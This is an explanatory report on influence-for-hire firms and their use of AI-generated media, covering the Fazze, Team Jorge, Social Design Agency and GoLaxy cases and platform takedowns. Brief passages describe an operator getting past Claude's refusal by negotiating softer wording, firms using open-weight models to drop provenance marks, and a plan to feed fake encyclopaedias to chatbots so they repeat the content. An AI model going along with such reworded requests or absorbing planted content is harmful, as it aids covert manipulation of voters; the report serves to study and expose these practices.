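# Influence-for-hire firms and synthetic media: the market, accountability and the law

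## What influence-for-hire firms sell

An influence-for-hire firm is a private company that clients pay to run all or part of an influence operation, which is an organised effort to shift opinion or behaviour while hiding who is behind it or how much support it has. Clients may be governments, political parties, businesses or individuals. Much of the work happens on social media through fake accounts, which pose as people or groups that do not exist or do not control them. A growing share uses synthetic media, meaning text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or substantially altered. Firms rarely admit to this work, so most public knowledge of it comes from exposed operations. This section begins with the Fazze affair of 2021 because some of the people Fazze tried to hire published its offer.

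### The Fazze affair

In May 2021 Mirko Drotschmann, a German journalist with more than 1.5 million YouTube subscribers, and Léo Grasset, a French science YouTuber, each received an email from a marketing agency called Fazze. Haynes and Carmichael (2021), in *The YouTubers who blew the whistle on an anti-vax plot*, reported for the BBC that the agency, whose client wished to stay anonymous, offered Grasset €2,000 to publicise supposedly leaked figures. The figures purported to show that the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine killed people at almost three times the rate of AstraZeneca's. The comparison was meaningless because somebody had pieced together death counts from countries where more people had received the Pfizer vaccine, and the counts included anyone who died some time after a dose, whatever the cause.

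Both men feigned interest to see the full brief, which told them to hide the sponsor and to "act like you have the passion and interest in this topic". Then they went public on Twitter. At least four other French and German influencers came forward to say that they had also turned Fazze down. An Indian and a Brazilian influencer, who had both promoted things for Fazze before, posted videos that matched the brief. They removed the videos after a German journalist contacted them, and did not reply to the journalist or the BBC.

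Fazze gave a London address, but the Russian news outlet Meduza reported in *Act like you have the passion* (2021) that Fazze was not among the 177 companies registered there. A firm named Adnow had used the address until June 2019, and Meduza traced it to an office in Moscow. A former employee told Meduza that he had applied for a job "supervising foreign bloggers", earned 25,000 rubles (about $340) a month, and worked mainly on food supplements and online games.

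One of the two directors of AdNow's British arm told the BBC that he had very little to do with Fazze, had not known about the vaccine contract and could not name the client. He said that AdNow's UK company and Fazze were both closing. Suspicion fell on Russia, which was exporting its own Sputnik V vaccine. The Russian embassy in London replied that Russia had no interest in undermining the global effort against the virus. Meduza's *You damn, dirty apes* (2021) notes that the Kremlin's spokesman had denied any campaign against Western vaccines as early as October 2020. Meduza's reporters noticed that some of the campaign's memes closely resembled images from a Russian state television broadcast, but they found nothing linking the authorities to the contract.

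Facebook searched its own systems after the press reports and announced a takedown in August. A takedown is the removal of a network of accounts by a platform, or of a user by an AI company, usually with a public report. According to Facebook's *July 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021), the company removed 65 Facebook accounts and 243 Instagram accounts, and found that the vaccine work had started half a year before anyone noticed. In November and December 2020, the accounts had spread memes, mostly to people in India and Latin America, claiming that AstraZeneca's vaccine would turn people into chimpanzees. The accounts then went quiet for five months before the Pfizer phase. Almost nobody paid attention to either phase. Roughly 10,000 Instagram posts carried the campaign's hashtags in one week of December, but the operation's Instagram posts received only about 1,000 likes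 in total. Facebook connected the network to Fazze but listed who had commissioned Fazze as an open question.

### Suppliers, firms and intermediaries

Fazze probably got its fake Facebook accounts from outside suppliers. Facebook judged that the accounts, which posed as Indian users, came from account farms in Bangladesh and Pakistan. Work is divided this way throughout the trade, with suppliers selling components, full-service firms assembling them into campaigns, and intermediaries bringing in clients.

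The suppliers include account farms, sellers of the one-time verification codes that platforms text to new users, makers of AI generation tools, and engagement sellers. Engagement sellers sell likes, views, comments and followers in bulk, usually without knowing or asking why the buyer wants them. Buying from these suppliers takes little effort. In test purchases, NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, has bought comments and views, as well as ready-to-use advertising accounts for Meta, TikTok and YouTube.

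Account farms supply firms with accounts that already have a history. In The Strategist's *Influence for hire* (2021), analysts at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute described networks in Chinese state-linked campaigns that had earlier advertised Indonesian IT support services, and Russian and Bangladeshi accounts that abruptly switched to Chinese. Thomas and Reyes (2023), in *Commercial Disinformation*, an explainer for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, describe a slower way to produce such accounts. Operators build an audience with cute animal pictures or television clips and later sell the account, sometimes to an influence-for-hire firm that wants followers immediately.

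An influence-for-hire firm supplies the plan, the content and the people who run the accounts. Thomas and Reyes call this business "disinformation as a service" and compare it to a marketing firm. They distinguish it from "disinformation as a product", which they compare to a shop. The operator of a product business has no client and earns money from advertising or merchandise by posting whatever draws a crowd. Firms with clients are paid for meeting targets, typically a number of posts, websites, followers or interactions. They often give the client a report of these counts, and they can fulfil the contract without changing anyone's mind.

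An intermediary is a person or company between the client and the firm, often a PR agency, a consultant or a shell company. It passes the client's brief and money to the firm, and gives the client an invoice that need not mention fake accounts. Outsiders know less about intermediaries than about any other part of the trade. Nobody has shown whether Fazze's client used one.

### The services

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes in unusual detail what one vendor may offer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned an account that it linked to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. It alleges that the company sold access to an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia. Anthropic's description of the case includes no reply from the company and identifies no paying client.

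The platform profiled audiences using census results and millions of voter records, looking for divisions over race, religion and royalty in each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies. It had about a thousand fake personas on X. It planted articles on a news site, "Malaysia Pulse", which put genuine Malaysian reporting through several rounds of AI rewriting and published the result under invented bylines. The site also reprinted Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets with the source removed. For amplification, users could choose on a dashboard how many artificial views each target should receive. The platform also used fabricated intelligence dossiers to smear an opposition politician and civil-society organisations. Anthropic found no evidence that the material had spread to genuine communities, and it could not verify the view counts on the operators' dashboards.

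Monitoring, or tracking what people say about a client or topic, is the most respectable of these services, but it easily blends into the others. In one case, Anthropic stopped an account working for, or on behalf of, a commercial intelligence vendor. The account used Claude to sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location and political leaning, and to write briefings that recommended counter-narratives. It was also assembling more than 255 synthetic accounts.

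*Hacks, Bots and Blackmail*, from the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), describes how undercover reporters recorded a group called Team Jorge offering false intelligence, hacking and blackmail alongside fake accounts. The reporters verified that the group could get into political targets' messaging accounts and run campaigns through fake accounts. In its sales pitch, Team Jorge also claimed to have worked on dozens of presidential elections. Other firms sell training. The *Research Note* (2026) from the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, traced a programme that the Israeli company BlackCore gave to government employees in Angola, which included launching a supervised influence operation. BlackCore had not answered repeated requests for comment when L'Orient Today published *Israeli firm BlackCore suspected of meddling in New York and Scotland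 votes* in June 2026.

Synthetic voices and avatars are the newest product these firms sell. The clearest example in Anthropic's report comes from a political movement rather than a hired firm. People whom Anthropic linked to the Iranian opposition group MEK animated AI-generated figures, gave them Persian speech and presented them as average Iranians. A firm could offer the same service to any client.

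### Where public relations ends

Public relations agencies and advertisers also take money to change minds, but disclosure separates their work from an influence operation. The Strategist article distinguishes disclosed political campaigning and government advertising from covert, inauthentic activity. The distinction does not depend on accuracy, since an advertisement can lie under its sponsor's name and an influence operation can spread true statements through invented people. Anthropic found a Kenyan operator producing posts in batches of 50 that praised a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Even if the praise was deserved, the posts meet the definition because they were meant to pass for spontaneous comments from ordinary citizens.

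Some companies sell both ordinary marketing and covert influence. The Kenyan operator used the same template, word for word, to market retail brands. Thomas and Reyes cite InsightID, a Jakarta marketing company that a 2019 investigation linked to a covert campaign about West Papua while it was also running advertisements for K-pop clients. The public relations industry calls the covert work "black PR", and the News Literacy Project's *‘Black PR’* says corporations buy it as well as governments and politicians.

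A publicly registered firm can still be linked to covert influence work. Many countries have some form of foreign-agent registration, which legally requires people to declare publicly that they are working to influence politics for a foreign client. According to a 2021 New York Times report, reprinted in the Deccan Herald, Facebook removed a set of Bolivian citizen groups and fact-checking pages as fakes. Stanford researchers traced their content to CLS Strategies, a Washington firm that had registered as a consultant with the Bolivian government. The firm placed its regional chief on leave but disputed that the work amounted to foreign interference.

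A state agency may use its own staff to do the same work as these firms, without any sale. Anthropic's report includes three Iranian state-aligned institutions whose people planned covert campaigns in-house. Russia has moved some of this work to private contractors. EUvsDisinfo, a project of the European Union's diplomatic service, describes the Social Design Agency and Structura as privately owned companies that now do much of what the St Petersburg troll factories used to do. Both fit the definition of an influence-for-hire firm because they are separate from their client, but an observer can learn little from them about what happens when a small political party or a mining company hires such a firm.

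### What generative AI replaced

Fazze's campaign is a fair example of the work just before language models took it over. For three days in December 2020, most of its posts under Portuguese hashtags carried memes in Hindi, and its instructions to influencers were in broken English. Any current chatbot would fix both problems. Profile photographs changed even earlier. Operators used to steal pictures of real people, which a reverse image search could expose, but by July 2021 Facebook was finding faces that were probably machine-generated in a network it linked to individuals associated with the Myanmar military.

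Copied text also used to expose networks, and the rewriting at "Malaysia Pulse" removes that clue. Firms save the most on writers and translators. EUvsDisinfo makes the strong claim that a laptop now does what once took a building full of staff. Anthropic's cases support the claim on output. One man in rural Bangladesh, rotating through 29 Claude accounts, produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories in favour of the Awami League. Anthropic found no proof that the party had directed or paid for the work, and no evidence that it reached people beyond the channels that carried it.

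Fazze also struggled with distribution, and AI has done much less to solve that problem. A model can write a thousand posts, but the accounts that publish them still have to get past a platform's checks and find readers. Automation has begun to help with running accounts. The Jerusalem Post, summarising a New York Times investigation of September 2026, reported that state-backed and private groups in China, Iran and Israel had used open-source AI to operate thousands of automated accounts. Finding an audience is harder. Only the paid influencers in the Fazze campaign drew any notice, because they brought their own followers, and the Russian state-media staff in Anthropic's report had established channels to publish on. Firms still find clients through contacts and salesmanship. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can raise both the quantity and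 the quality of foreign campaigns but leaves open whether they move public opinion.

AI developers have limited control over who uses their tools. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) predicted that marketing firms would keep access to restricted models because they have lawful uses for them, even as more political actors hired such firms. The Malaysian platform fits the prediction. It presented itself as a defensive cyber-intelligence and counter-disinformation service, and when Claude refused a request, the operator negotiated softer wording and continued building. A firm can also bypass the developer by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. That weakens provenance marking, which uses watermarks or signed metadata to record that AI made or edited a file, because a firm running its own copy can often leave the mark out.

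### Why clients buy instead of building

The reason observers give most often for hiring these firms is deniability. Facebook said in discussing Fazze that hiring a firm lets the ultimate beneficiary obscure its part in the operation. EUvsDisinfo compares the firms to mercenaries and adds that a government can try riskier tactics, such as deepfakes or hacking, when its own employees don't carry them out. Some contractors, once caught, have claimed that they acted without the client's knowledge or only to win future business, and such claims are hard to disprove.

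Hiring a firm also saves time, because it already has the accounts, writers and list of influencers that a ministry or campaign office would need months to assemble. The client pays only for the weeks when it needs the firm. Each wave of the Fazze campaign coincided with regulators' decisions on the vaccine it attacked, and a client with its own team would have had to keep that team idle for the five months between waves. The fees are modest by the standards of political campaigning. Where the law requires disclosure, firms have reported billing tens of thousands of dollars for packages that included conventional consulting.

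Graham Brookie of the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, quoted in the New York Times report, warned that hired firms are harder to control and may cheat their clients by inflating budgets or billing for work they never did. A client who wanted secrecy would also have difficulty suing.

### How anyone knows

The firms remove online traces of their work after exposure. Fazze appears to have deleted most of its articles within weeks, and its staff removed the company's name from their online profiles. BlackCore removed its online presence after Reuters made enquiries. What firms say about themselves before exposure is usually advertising. Hired operators also tend to attract more notice than their clients, as *Influence for Hire*, a commentary from the Singapore policy school RSIS, observed of campaigns in Asia. Investigators make mistakes as well. The Carnegie Endowment (2022)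 reported that a third of researchers in the field surveyed in 2020 worried about the lack of shared standards, and it warned that wrong or overblown conclusions could lead to false alarms and bad policy.

The evidence therefore comes in pieces from different sources. Leaked files and undercover recordings show what firms tell clients, including their boasts. Takedown reports come from companies that can see accounts and prompts on their own systems but very little elsewhere. Researchers buy fake engagement to learn what it costs and whether platforms remove it. Published contracts and interviews with former workers show how the business runs day to day, as the Fazze employee's account of his pay did. Experiments test whether the content persuades anyone. Courts and sanctions authorities can compel documents, which journalists cannot, but they take up few cases.

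Much of this work aims at attribution, which means showing which tool made the content, which operator ran the accounts and which client paid. Proving one does not prove the others. In the Fazze case, two YouTubers, a few reporters and Facebook's investigators identified the operator within three months but did not find the client's name.

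## What leaked files and undercover recordings show

In the Fazze affair, outsiders saw the brief that the agency sent to influencers but not what it told its client. Three later cases fill that gap and give unusual detail about staff, software and working methods. In 2022 journalists posing as clients recorded the Israeli group Team Jorge. In 2024 thousands of internal files from the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow contractor, reached European newsrooms, and a second batch followed in 2026. In 2025 researchers at Vanderbilt University published documents from GoLaxy, a technology company in Beijing.

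### Team Jorge

Reporters from Radio France, Haaretz and TheMarker made the recordings for a consortium coordinated by the non-profit Forbidden Stories. According to *Team Jorge* (Andrzejewski, 2023), they posed as agents of an African leader who wanted an election postponed or cancelled. After getting past several intermediaries, including former intelligence officers and communications experts, they met a man who called himself Jorge three times online and once at an office in Modi'in, Israel, between July and December 2022. They learned his name from an email exchange from May 2015, in which Alexander Nix of Cambridge Analytica, the British consultancy later notorious for its use of Facebook data, asked who Jorge was. A colleague answered that Tal Hanan was the chief executive of a company called Demoman International. Hanan denied "any wrong doing".

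The reporters could not confirm Hanan's claim that he had about 100 employees around the world. They met only a handful of people, some of whom later distanced themselves. Mashi Meidan, a former Israeli government employee who attended most of the meetings, said through his lawyers that he had never had any association with an entity called Team Jorge. Hanan also passed off other companies' products as part of his service, showing slides from TA9, an Israeli surveillance company, with its logo removed. TA9 said that it had never done business with him and that anyone could find such screenshots on its website. This suggests a small brokerage in which one well-connected salesman combined his own software, a circle of associates and material taken from other companies.

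Hanan's software, Advanced Impact Media Solutions (AIMS), was real. He said it controlled more than 30,000 fake accounts on Facebook, Twitter, Instagram, Amazon and other services. An associate told the reporters that one operator could handle 300 profiles. At that rate, 30,000 accounts would need 100 operators, which is as many staff as Hanan claimed to have. AIMS could also generate text. When Hanan typed in a few keywords about Chad's president and asked for ten hostile tweets, they appeared 12 seconds later. One referred to "President Brother Déby", apparently because the program had run two keywords together. Synthetic media otherwise played a small part, and the profile pictures seem to have been photographs stolen from real people.

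To test the network, the reporters asked Hanan to spread a rumour they had chosen, that an emu famous on the internet had died. This was a better check than a list of past successes because he could not have prepared the result. The consortium then used the accounts that had pushed the rumour's hashtag to trace about 20 earlier campaigns on almost every continent, though it often could not say who had paid for them. In one, the accounts attacked the UK Health Security Agency after it began investigating a laboratory over some 43,000 false negative Covid tests. Benefiting from the campaign would not prove that the laboratory's owner had paid for it, and the owner denied any link and said it had not known that Hanan existed.

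During a demonstration, Hanan sent messages from the Telegram accounts of African officials, then deleted them on the sender's side but forgot to delete them on the recipient's. The reporters confirmed the hacking by finding a recipient who still had the messages. This established that Hanan had been inside accounts belonging to people close to William Ruto shortly before Kenya's 2022 presidential election. It is less certain that the group interfered in the election itself. Bird.bg's *The Jorge Team* lists apparent interference among the known facts, while Andrzejewski writes that no definitive proof ties the group to attempts to manipulate the election.

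Hanan also boasted that he could place stories on French television, and played a clip from the news channel BFM TV about sanctions hurting yacht builders in Monaco. The broadcast was genuine, and the channel suspended the presenter, Rachid M'Barki, when the consortium asked about it. M'Barki said that he had exercised his editorial free will and followed the instructions of an intermediary, Jean-Pierre Duthion, and that he might have been tricked. Duthion confirmed working on the yacht story but denied paying M'Barki. He would not name his client, and said such deals pass through a series of intermediaries who do not know who the final client is. People in the trade rarely describe this layer, its least visible. Without a named client, the main evidence that Hanan was involved in the broadcast is his own claim.

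Hanan asked for about €6 million for the African election. A brochure he had sent to Cambridge Analytica in 2015 quoted $160,000 for eight weeks of research and preparation, plus $40,000 for travel. These are asking prices, and the reporters never established how clients paid him. He did not sell the hacking through Demoman, which is registered with Israel's defence ministry. Israeli law forbids selling hacking services for use in foreign political campaigns.

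### The Social Design Agency

Ilya Gambashidze, a political consultant, founded the SDA in December 2017. Shekhovtsov, in *The Kremlin's New Contractors*, describes him as a manager of regional election campaigns whose companies won government contracts for public relations, media and research. The firm began its foreign work in 2022 or slightly earlier, mainly for the office of the Russian president. In a handbook from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, Darejan Tsurtsumia and James Pamment explain that Sergei Kiriyenko, Vladimir Putin's first deputy chief of staff, oversees a network of such companies and non-profits. The SDA and its sister company Structura often act as one firm but bid separately for government contracts, which creates an illusion of competition.

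Delfi Estonia and three German news organisations obtained the first files, which came from the SDA's servers. Laine and Morozova (2024) found in *Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory* that the files were consistent with an FBI affidavit released the same month and included several documents the FBI had cited. Before they knew of the files, Latvian researchers had seen signs of the campaign when thousands of automated posts flooded X one evening in February 2024, according to EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers.

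The second leak contained several dozen files, including screenshots of a chat tool that SDA staff shared with presidential officials. Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026), in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West*, matched some of the messages to later events. In one message, sent before 23 January 2025, an official reported that a statement from a retired French general was ready. According to the official, it said that Russia was winning and peace would come on Moscow's terms. In April 2025 the state news agency TASS published an interview in which the general predicted much the same. The match suggests the chat is authentic, though it does not show what the general knew. Many of the other files name no author, so the reporters could not always tell whether a plan came from the firm or its client. Neither the firm nor the client answered the reporters' questions.

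A staff list names at least 107 people, most of them spread across Russia's cities and regions. According to Euromaidan Press (2024), 24 of them monitored more than 1,000 opinion leaders in six languages every day. Others were called "ideologists", and the firm also employed cartoonists, eight "commentators" and a "bot farm operator". The firm bought much of its software from ordinary Russian suppliers. Tsurtsumia and Pamment identify a commercial social media tracking tool that any consumer brand might use, and a browser that hides the signs websites use to link one user's accounts. They think the firm probably also used a commercial chatbot service to simulate lively discussion in Ukrainian chat groups.

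Doppelgänger, the operation that made the SDA known, started around the time of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Its operators copied the websites of newspapers such as *Der Spiegel* and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, published articles against Ukraine or the German government on the copies, and spread the links through fake accounts and paid Facebook advertisements. They also ran news sites they had invented. Journalists and researchers exposed the operation in the summer of 2022, but it continued. *To be continued* (Frühwirth and Smirnova, 2024) cites a German Foreign Office count of 12,970 German-language articles between March 2023 and May 2024. The ministry assumed that the operators had used generative AI to write or translate that many articles.

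The evidence for synthetic media in the SDA's work is firmer for video. Recorded Future's *"Operation Undercut" Shows Multifaceted Nature of SDA's Influence Operations* (2024) attributes a series of videos with AI-generated voiceovers to the firm with near certainty. The series had been running since at least December 2023. The firm planned to do much more in 2026. A planning file from the second leak, published in translation in *Projects 2026* on Khodorkovsky's blog, set a monthly target of 540 short news videos for France under the heading "AI News". It also described imitation encyclopaedias about Germany and Armenia. Staff were to edit 100 articles a month in each, push them up the search rankings and feed them to six AI platforms, presumably so that chatbots would repeat the content. Nobody has verified how many of these targets the firm met.

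Less is known about what the SDA earned. Kiriyenko secured €600 million from the state budget for his network in 2023, but the large sums that Tsurtsumia and Pamment list went to non-profits aimed mainly at Russians, including nearly €220 million for one that makes patriotic films, games and television series. In the files of a separate Russian operation, Forbidden Stories found payments to journalists and outlets of up to $600 for coverage in Benin, $2,500 in Argentina and $10,000 for an article on Libya.

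By 2025 the work had moved offline. The second leak contains a report on an operation that September in which men left severed pig heads outside nine mosques and Muslim cultural centres in and around Paris. The report includes previously unpublished photographs of the heads. A Serbian court convicted three men over the attack and found that Russian intelligence had directed them. The leaked files point instead to the SDA and the presidential administration. Both accounts could be true, but nobody has yet shown how the three organisations shared the work.

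### GoLaxy

In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a former US government technologist now at Vanderbilt, a link to 399 pages of documents in Mandarin. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that he first took them for spam, then pasted sections into a language model to see what they were. Brett Benson, a political scientist who speaks Mandarin, was also sceptical at first. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reported that an employee unhappy with wages and working conditions appeared to have leaked the documents. Most of them are undated, and most of the dated ones come from 2020, 2022 and 2023.

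GoLaxy grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) traces it to a software laboratory in the academy's computing institute, whose deputy director is also GoLaxy's chairman. The company employs nearly 1,000 people, and its investors include Sugon, a state-controlled supercomputer maker. In the files, GoLaxy claims to have worked for the Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency. This claim has better support than most. Former US officials told The New York Times that American agencies had information confirming such partnerships, and Ohlberg notes that GoLaxy had publicly listed security and military bodies as clients. Defense One (2025) reports that no public evidence confirms direct government control.

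The files show much more about what the company built than about how it used those tools. It built a system for collecting posts and user data on a large scale, including 1.8 million WeChat articles a day. It says it used such data to assemble profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures, though the files do not show how detailed the profiles are. It also developed the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro, which it says can follow political debates, pick targets and quickly produce counter-messages. The company's website later advertised that it used models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, but most of the dated files are too old to show what those models added.

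GoLaxy's proposals are clearest for Taiwan. In December 2023, a month before the presidential election there, the company recommended messages that it or others could push to exploit divisions in public opinion. The New York Times could not establish whether anyone used GoPro to generate or distribute them.

The files describe two of GoLaxy's deployments in more detail. During China's Covid lockdowns, the company used fake Facebook accounts, much like those of Russian troll farms, to amplify Elon Musk's praise of the government's policies. The effort seems to have made little difference. In Hong Kong, the company identified some 180,000 Twitter accounts while countering opposition to the 2020 national security law, then spread messages that played down the dissent. Neither deployment required the adaptive AI personas that drew most attention when the files came out. US officials saw no evidence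 that GoLaxy had run an operation in the United States.

GoLaxy called the information "misinformation" in its response to The New York Times. It denied building any bot network or doing any work related to Hong Kong or elections, and said its products relied mainly on open-source data and did not specially target US officials. It described itself as "purely independent" and unaffiliated with any government agency. After the newspaper contacted it, GoLaxy removed references to its national security work from its website.

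Goldstein and Benson drew a stronger conclusion than the files alone support. In an essay that The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reprinted, they wrote that GoLaxy was already carrying out operations in which AI-generated narratives shift politics unnoticed. Ohlberg's account, written eight months later, fits the evidence better. She reports that researchers found the fake accounts in the files were at an early stage of development, and that fully autonomous systems across the industry were still mostly in testing. Even so, she expects generative AI to remove some obstacles that have held back Chinese operators abroad, and language models have improved greatly since the dated files were written.

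### Three kinds of business

How each firm earned its money affected what it sold. Hanan had to keep finding buyers, so he took almost anyone. Max Hoppenstedt of *Der Spiegel*, quoted in the magazine *D+C*, said the group would work for despots and disreputable businessmen. Its main assets were software, contacts and a false name. Clients got confidentiality, and outsiders who tried to identify them by working back from the accounts usually failed.

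The SDA did not need to look for buyers in the same way. It produced content to monthly quotas for officials who supervised it closely, and one project for Germany and France called for 60 cartoons, 180 memes and 400 comments on articles. Because the officials and the contractor met so often, the client left written records that Hanan's clients did not. The FBI affidavit refers to notes from at least 20 meetings at the presidential administration in a single year. Tsurtsumia and Pamment doubt that a business like this could survive in a competitive market, or in peacetime.

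GoLaxy is closer to an ordinary software company, and Ohlberg argues that it is typical of a much larger industry. A 2016 directive made Chinese government units at every level responsible for responding promptly to outbreaks of public criticism. Since then, courts, hospitals, universities and tax offices have routinely bought services that monitor what people say about them online. Agencies hire many vendors, often local ones, and no single supplier dominates. A large share of the vendors belong to state media groups or have other ties to them. Many vendors also sell systems for managing paid or volunteer commenters, and these systems still depend heavily on human operators.

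Foreign operations grew out of this domestic trade. Because criticism that starts abroad can spread to China, even small Chinese cities with little international exposure now ask their suppliers to cover Western platforms and control thousands of fake accounts there. Only a few firms try to sell to the military and intelligence services. One is the publicly listed company TRS, which names the Ministry of State Security as a customer and offers a system for managing online commenters. Ohlberg cautions that nobody knows whether the security services use that system. For these companies, influence work abroad is a sideline to steady domestic work, so exposing a foreign operation threatens only a small part of their business.

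### How far to believe the figures

All three firms had reasons to exaggerate. Hanan was pitching to what he thought was a rich client, and he claimed to have worked on 33 presidential campaigns, 27 of them successful, but gave no names that anyone could check. GoLaxy wrote that its system had "already produced certain political effects" but gave no evidence. The SDA was reporting to officials who already paid it and could ask for results.

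The SDA's best-known claim is that it produced 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024, or about 280,000 a day. The firm had eight commentators on staff, so if the number is real, automated accounts must have posted nearly all of them. Nobody outside the firm has confirmed the number, and even an accurate count would not show how many people read the comments. In its internal reports, the firm also claimed more than 86 million views worldwide for an invented story about the Ukrainian president buying an apartment in Dubai, and over ten million for one about the Armenian prime minister's supposed villa in Marseille. The stories did circulate and fact-checkers debunked them, but the view totals are the firm's own and do not separate people who believed the stories from people who read the corrections.

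Investigators have mostly been able to confirm that something existed or happened, as with Hanan's fake accounts or the cloned newspapers. They can also confirm links between firms and governments when court records or officials describe them independently. They can almost never confirm totals or effects, because the firm chooses what to count and a leak only reproduces the firm's figures.

The documents are more reliable where they are unflattering, because a company has little reason to invent its own difficulties. According to Ohlberg, the GoLaxy files describe trouble creating convincing personas on Facebook, a shortage of funds, and platforms that detected coordinated accounts so well that the firm gave up bulk automation. An SDA analysis of the 2024 European elections called the firm's social media campaign a serious success, but its warning that gains for the far right might not help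 Russia is better evidence of what the firm's analysts believed. The analysis pointed out that Giorgia Meloni supports Ukraine and that Marine Le Pen had publicly applauded Ukraine's president.

### Selling to the client

Several researchers who have studied the SDA's files think its main success was persuading the people who paid it. In *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025) analysed more than 3,000 of the documents and concluded that others had overestimated the operation's impact, and that the firm had used the countermeasures taken against it to strengthen its own position. Thomas Rid, a Johns Hopkins professor who also read the files, titled his article on them "The Lies Russia Tells Itself" (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024).

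The firm measured its results by polling targets as well as by posts and views. A project in Germany would count as a success if the far-right party Alternative for Germany reached 20 percent, or if 55 percent of Germans were unwilling to sacrifice their well-being for victory over Russia. Inflation, migration and the parties' own campaigning can all move such numbers, so the firm could claim credit for a rise it had not caused.

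The SDA also treated exposure as an achievement. In a promotional video, Gambashidze, wearing a military jacket, took off his sunglasses to dramatic music and announced that French intelligence had exposed Doppelgänger. Euromaidan Press judged that he was probably addressing clients. The report on the pig heads ends with a long list of news articles about the attack. When vandals damaged hundreds of German cars in an apparent attempt to discredit the Green Party, a participant in the leaked chats sent a presidential official a link with the comment "Deutsche Welle is writing about us." On this view, Western journalists and governments that described the SDA as a formidable threat were helping it promote itself to clients.

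Some evidence suggests that the SDA did not simply enjoy publicity. After the FBI affidavit appeared in September 2024, Alethea's *Stormkiller* found a network of X accounts spreading fake videos in which well-known investigators supposedly blamed Ukraine for Russia's operations. Alethea, a company that tracks disinformation, links the network with moderate confidence to operations associated with Doppelgänger, but not directly to the SDA. Frühwirth and Smirnova also describe the operators hurriedly securing an advertising-tracking system in July 2024, on the day researchers published details of the infrastructure. The firm seems to have been more comfortable with exposure of its name than of its servers.

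Some of the SDA's fabrications also spread. Sofia Zakharova, a senior presidential official, boasted at a 2023 meeting that Americans had published a story her team had invented about child abductions, and a related claim about Ukrainian children's organs reached some US politicians. Laine and colleagues quote an unnamed analyst at the Helsinki research centre Hybrid CoE, who argued that the effects may take years to show. These points weaken any claim that the work achieved nothing, but they do not support the figures the firm gave its client.

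The client may not have been fooled, which is a harder problem for the argument. According to one leaked message, taking part in influence campaigns all over the world strengthens "the image of a global Russian power". If officials were paying for that image, the SDA gave them what they ordered by producing headlines. The chats show that officials did not trust the firm blindly. After the 2024 leak, Zakharova demanded to know why Gambashidze's staff had taken notes at closed-door meetings, and by June 2025 someone was reporting to her on how often he came to the office.

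## What platform and AI company takedown reports show

Takedown reports draw on records that platforms and AI companies collect on their own servers, outside the firm's control. They can give a very different impression of a firm than its leaked files, which contain the figures it chose to write down. In its internal reports, the Social Design Agency (SDA) claimed tens of millions of views for single stories. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), which covers networks removed mostly in the first half of the year, describes an SDA network aimed at the EU and Ukraine. It had 10 Facebook accounts, 7 Pages and 4 Instagram accounts, and about 1,300 accounts followed its Pages. Meta can count only what happens on its own services, and the SDA was also active elsewhere.

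### How investigators build a case

Some cases begin with a tip from outside. Facebook began its search for Fazze after press reports, and in 2026 Meta found a Russian network after OpenAI passed on information. Other cases begin when Meta's own staff look into a region or an election. Once investigators find the first suspicious accounts, they search for others with something in common.

Platforms can compare logins, devices, phone numbers, payment details and Page administrators. In its 2026 report, Meta describes Pages that sat dormant and then changed their names at the same moment, and separate accounts that published identical posts in quick succession. The Russian network presented a fictitious think tank, the International Burke Institute, as an Israeli institution, but paid for some of its advertisements in Guatemalan quetzales. Using AI to write better posts does not hide such clues,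 which is why Meta believes its detection methods have held up against AI-generated text. The clues also suit Meta's rule against what it calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which applies to false identities and coordination regardless of what the posts say.

Operators respond by routing traffic through proxy servers and using separate devices for each brand they run. Even when these precautions fail, the platform may identify only the operator. Another Russian network in the 2026 report attacked the governments of Moldova and Ukraine and promoted the government of the Central African Republic. It also made videos meant to influence court proceedings over an extradition request in the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. This mixture of subjects suggests that the network had several customers. Meta attributed the network to Russian individuals, some of whom it had suspected of ties to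 the old St Petersburg troll factory, but did not say whether anyone had paid them.

An AI company sees an earlier stage of the work than a platform does, including drafts that nobody ever posts. In one case in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the users asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, and for help tidying lists of usernames. They also had it polish their work reports, which no platform would have seen and which revealed how they thought about avoiding detection. But an AI company can't directly see what happens to a text or image once the user copies it out. OpenAI traced one edited picture to X, but could describe the account that posted it only as "likely inauthentic".

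Operators also divide their work between suppliers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes users, apparently from China, who seemed to have used another American laboratory's models as well as OpenAI's. Each AI company therefore sees only some of the drafts, each platform sees only some of the accounts, and normally none of them sees the contract for the work.

### Archimedes Group

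In January 2019 Facebook banned Twinmark Media Enterprises, a company in the Philippines, according to Meta's list of its takedowns. That May it banned Archimedes Group, a political consulting and lobbying firm in Tel Aviv. The Archimedes case drew attention because the firm had worked on the politics of many countries at once.

The company removed 65 Facebook accounts, 161 Pages, dozens of groups and four Instagram accounts, according to an Associated Press report carried by Arab News. The Pages had 2.8 million followers between them. The operators had spent about $800,000 on advertisements, paying in Brazilian reals, Israeli shekels and US dollars. The firm bought the first advertisements in 2012 and the last seven years later, in the month before the ban.

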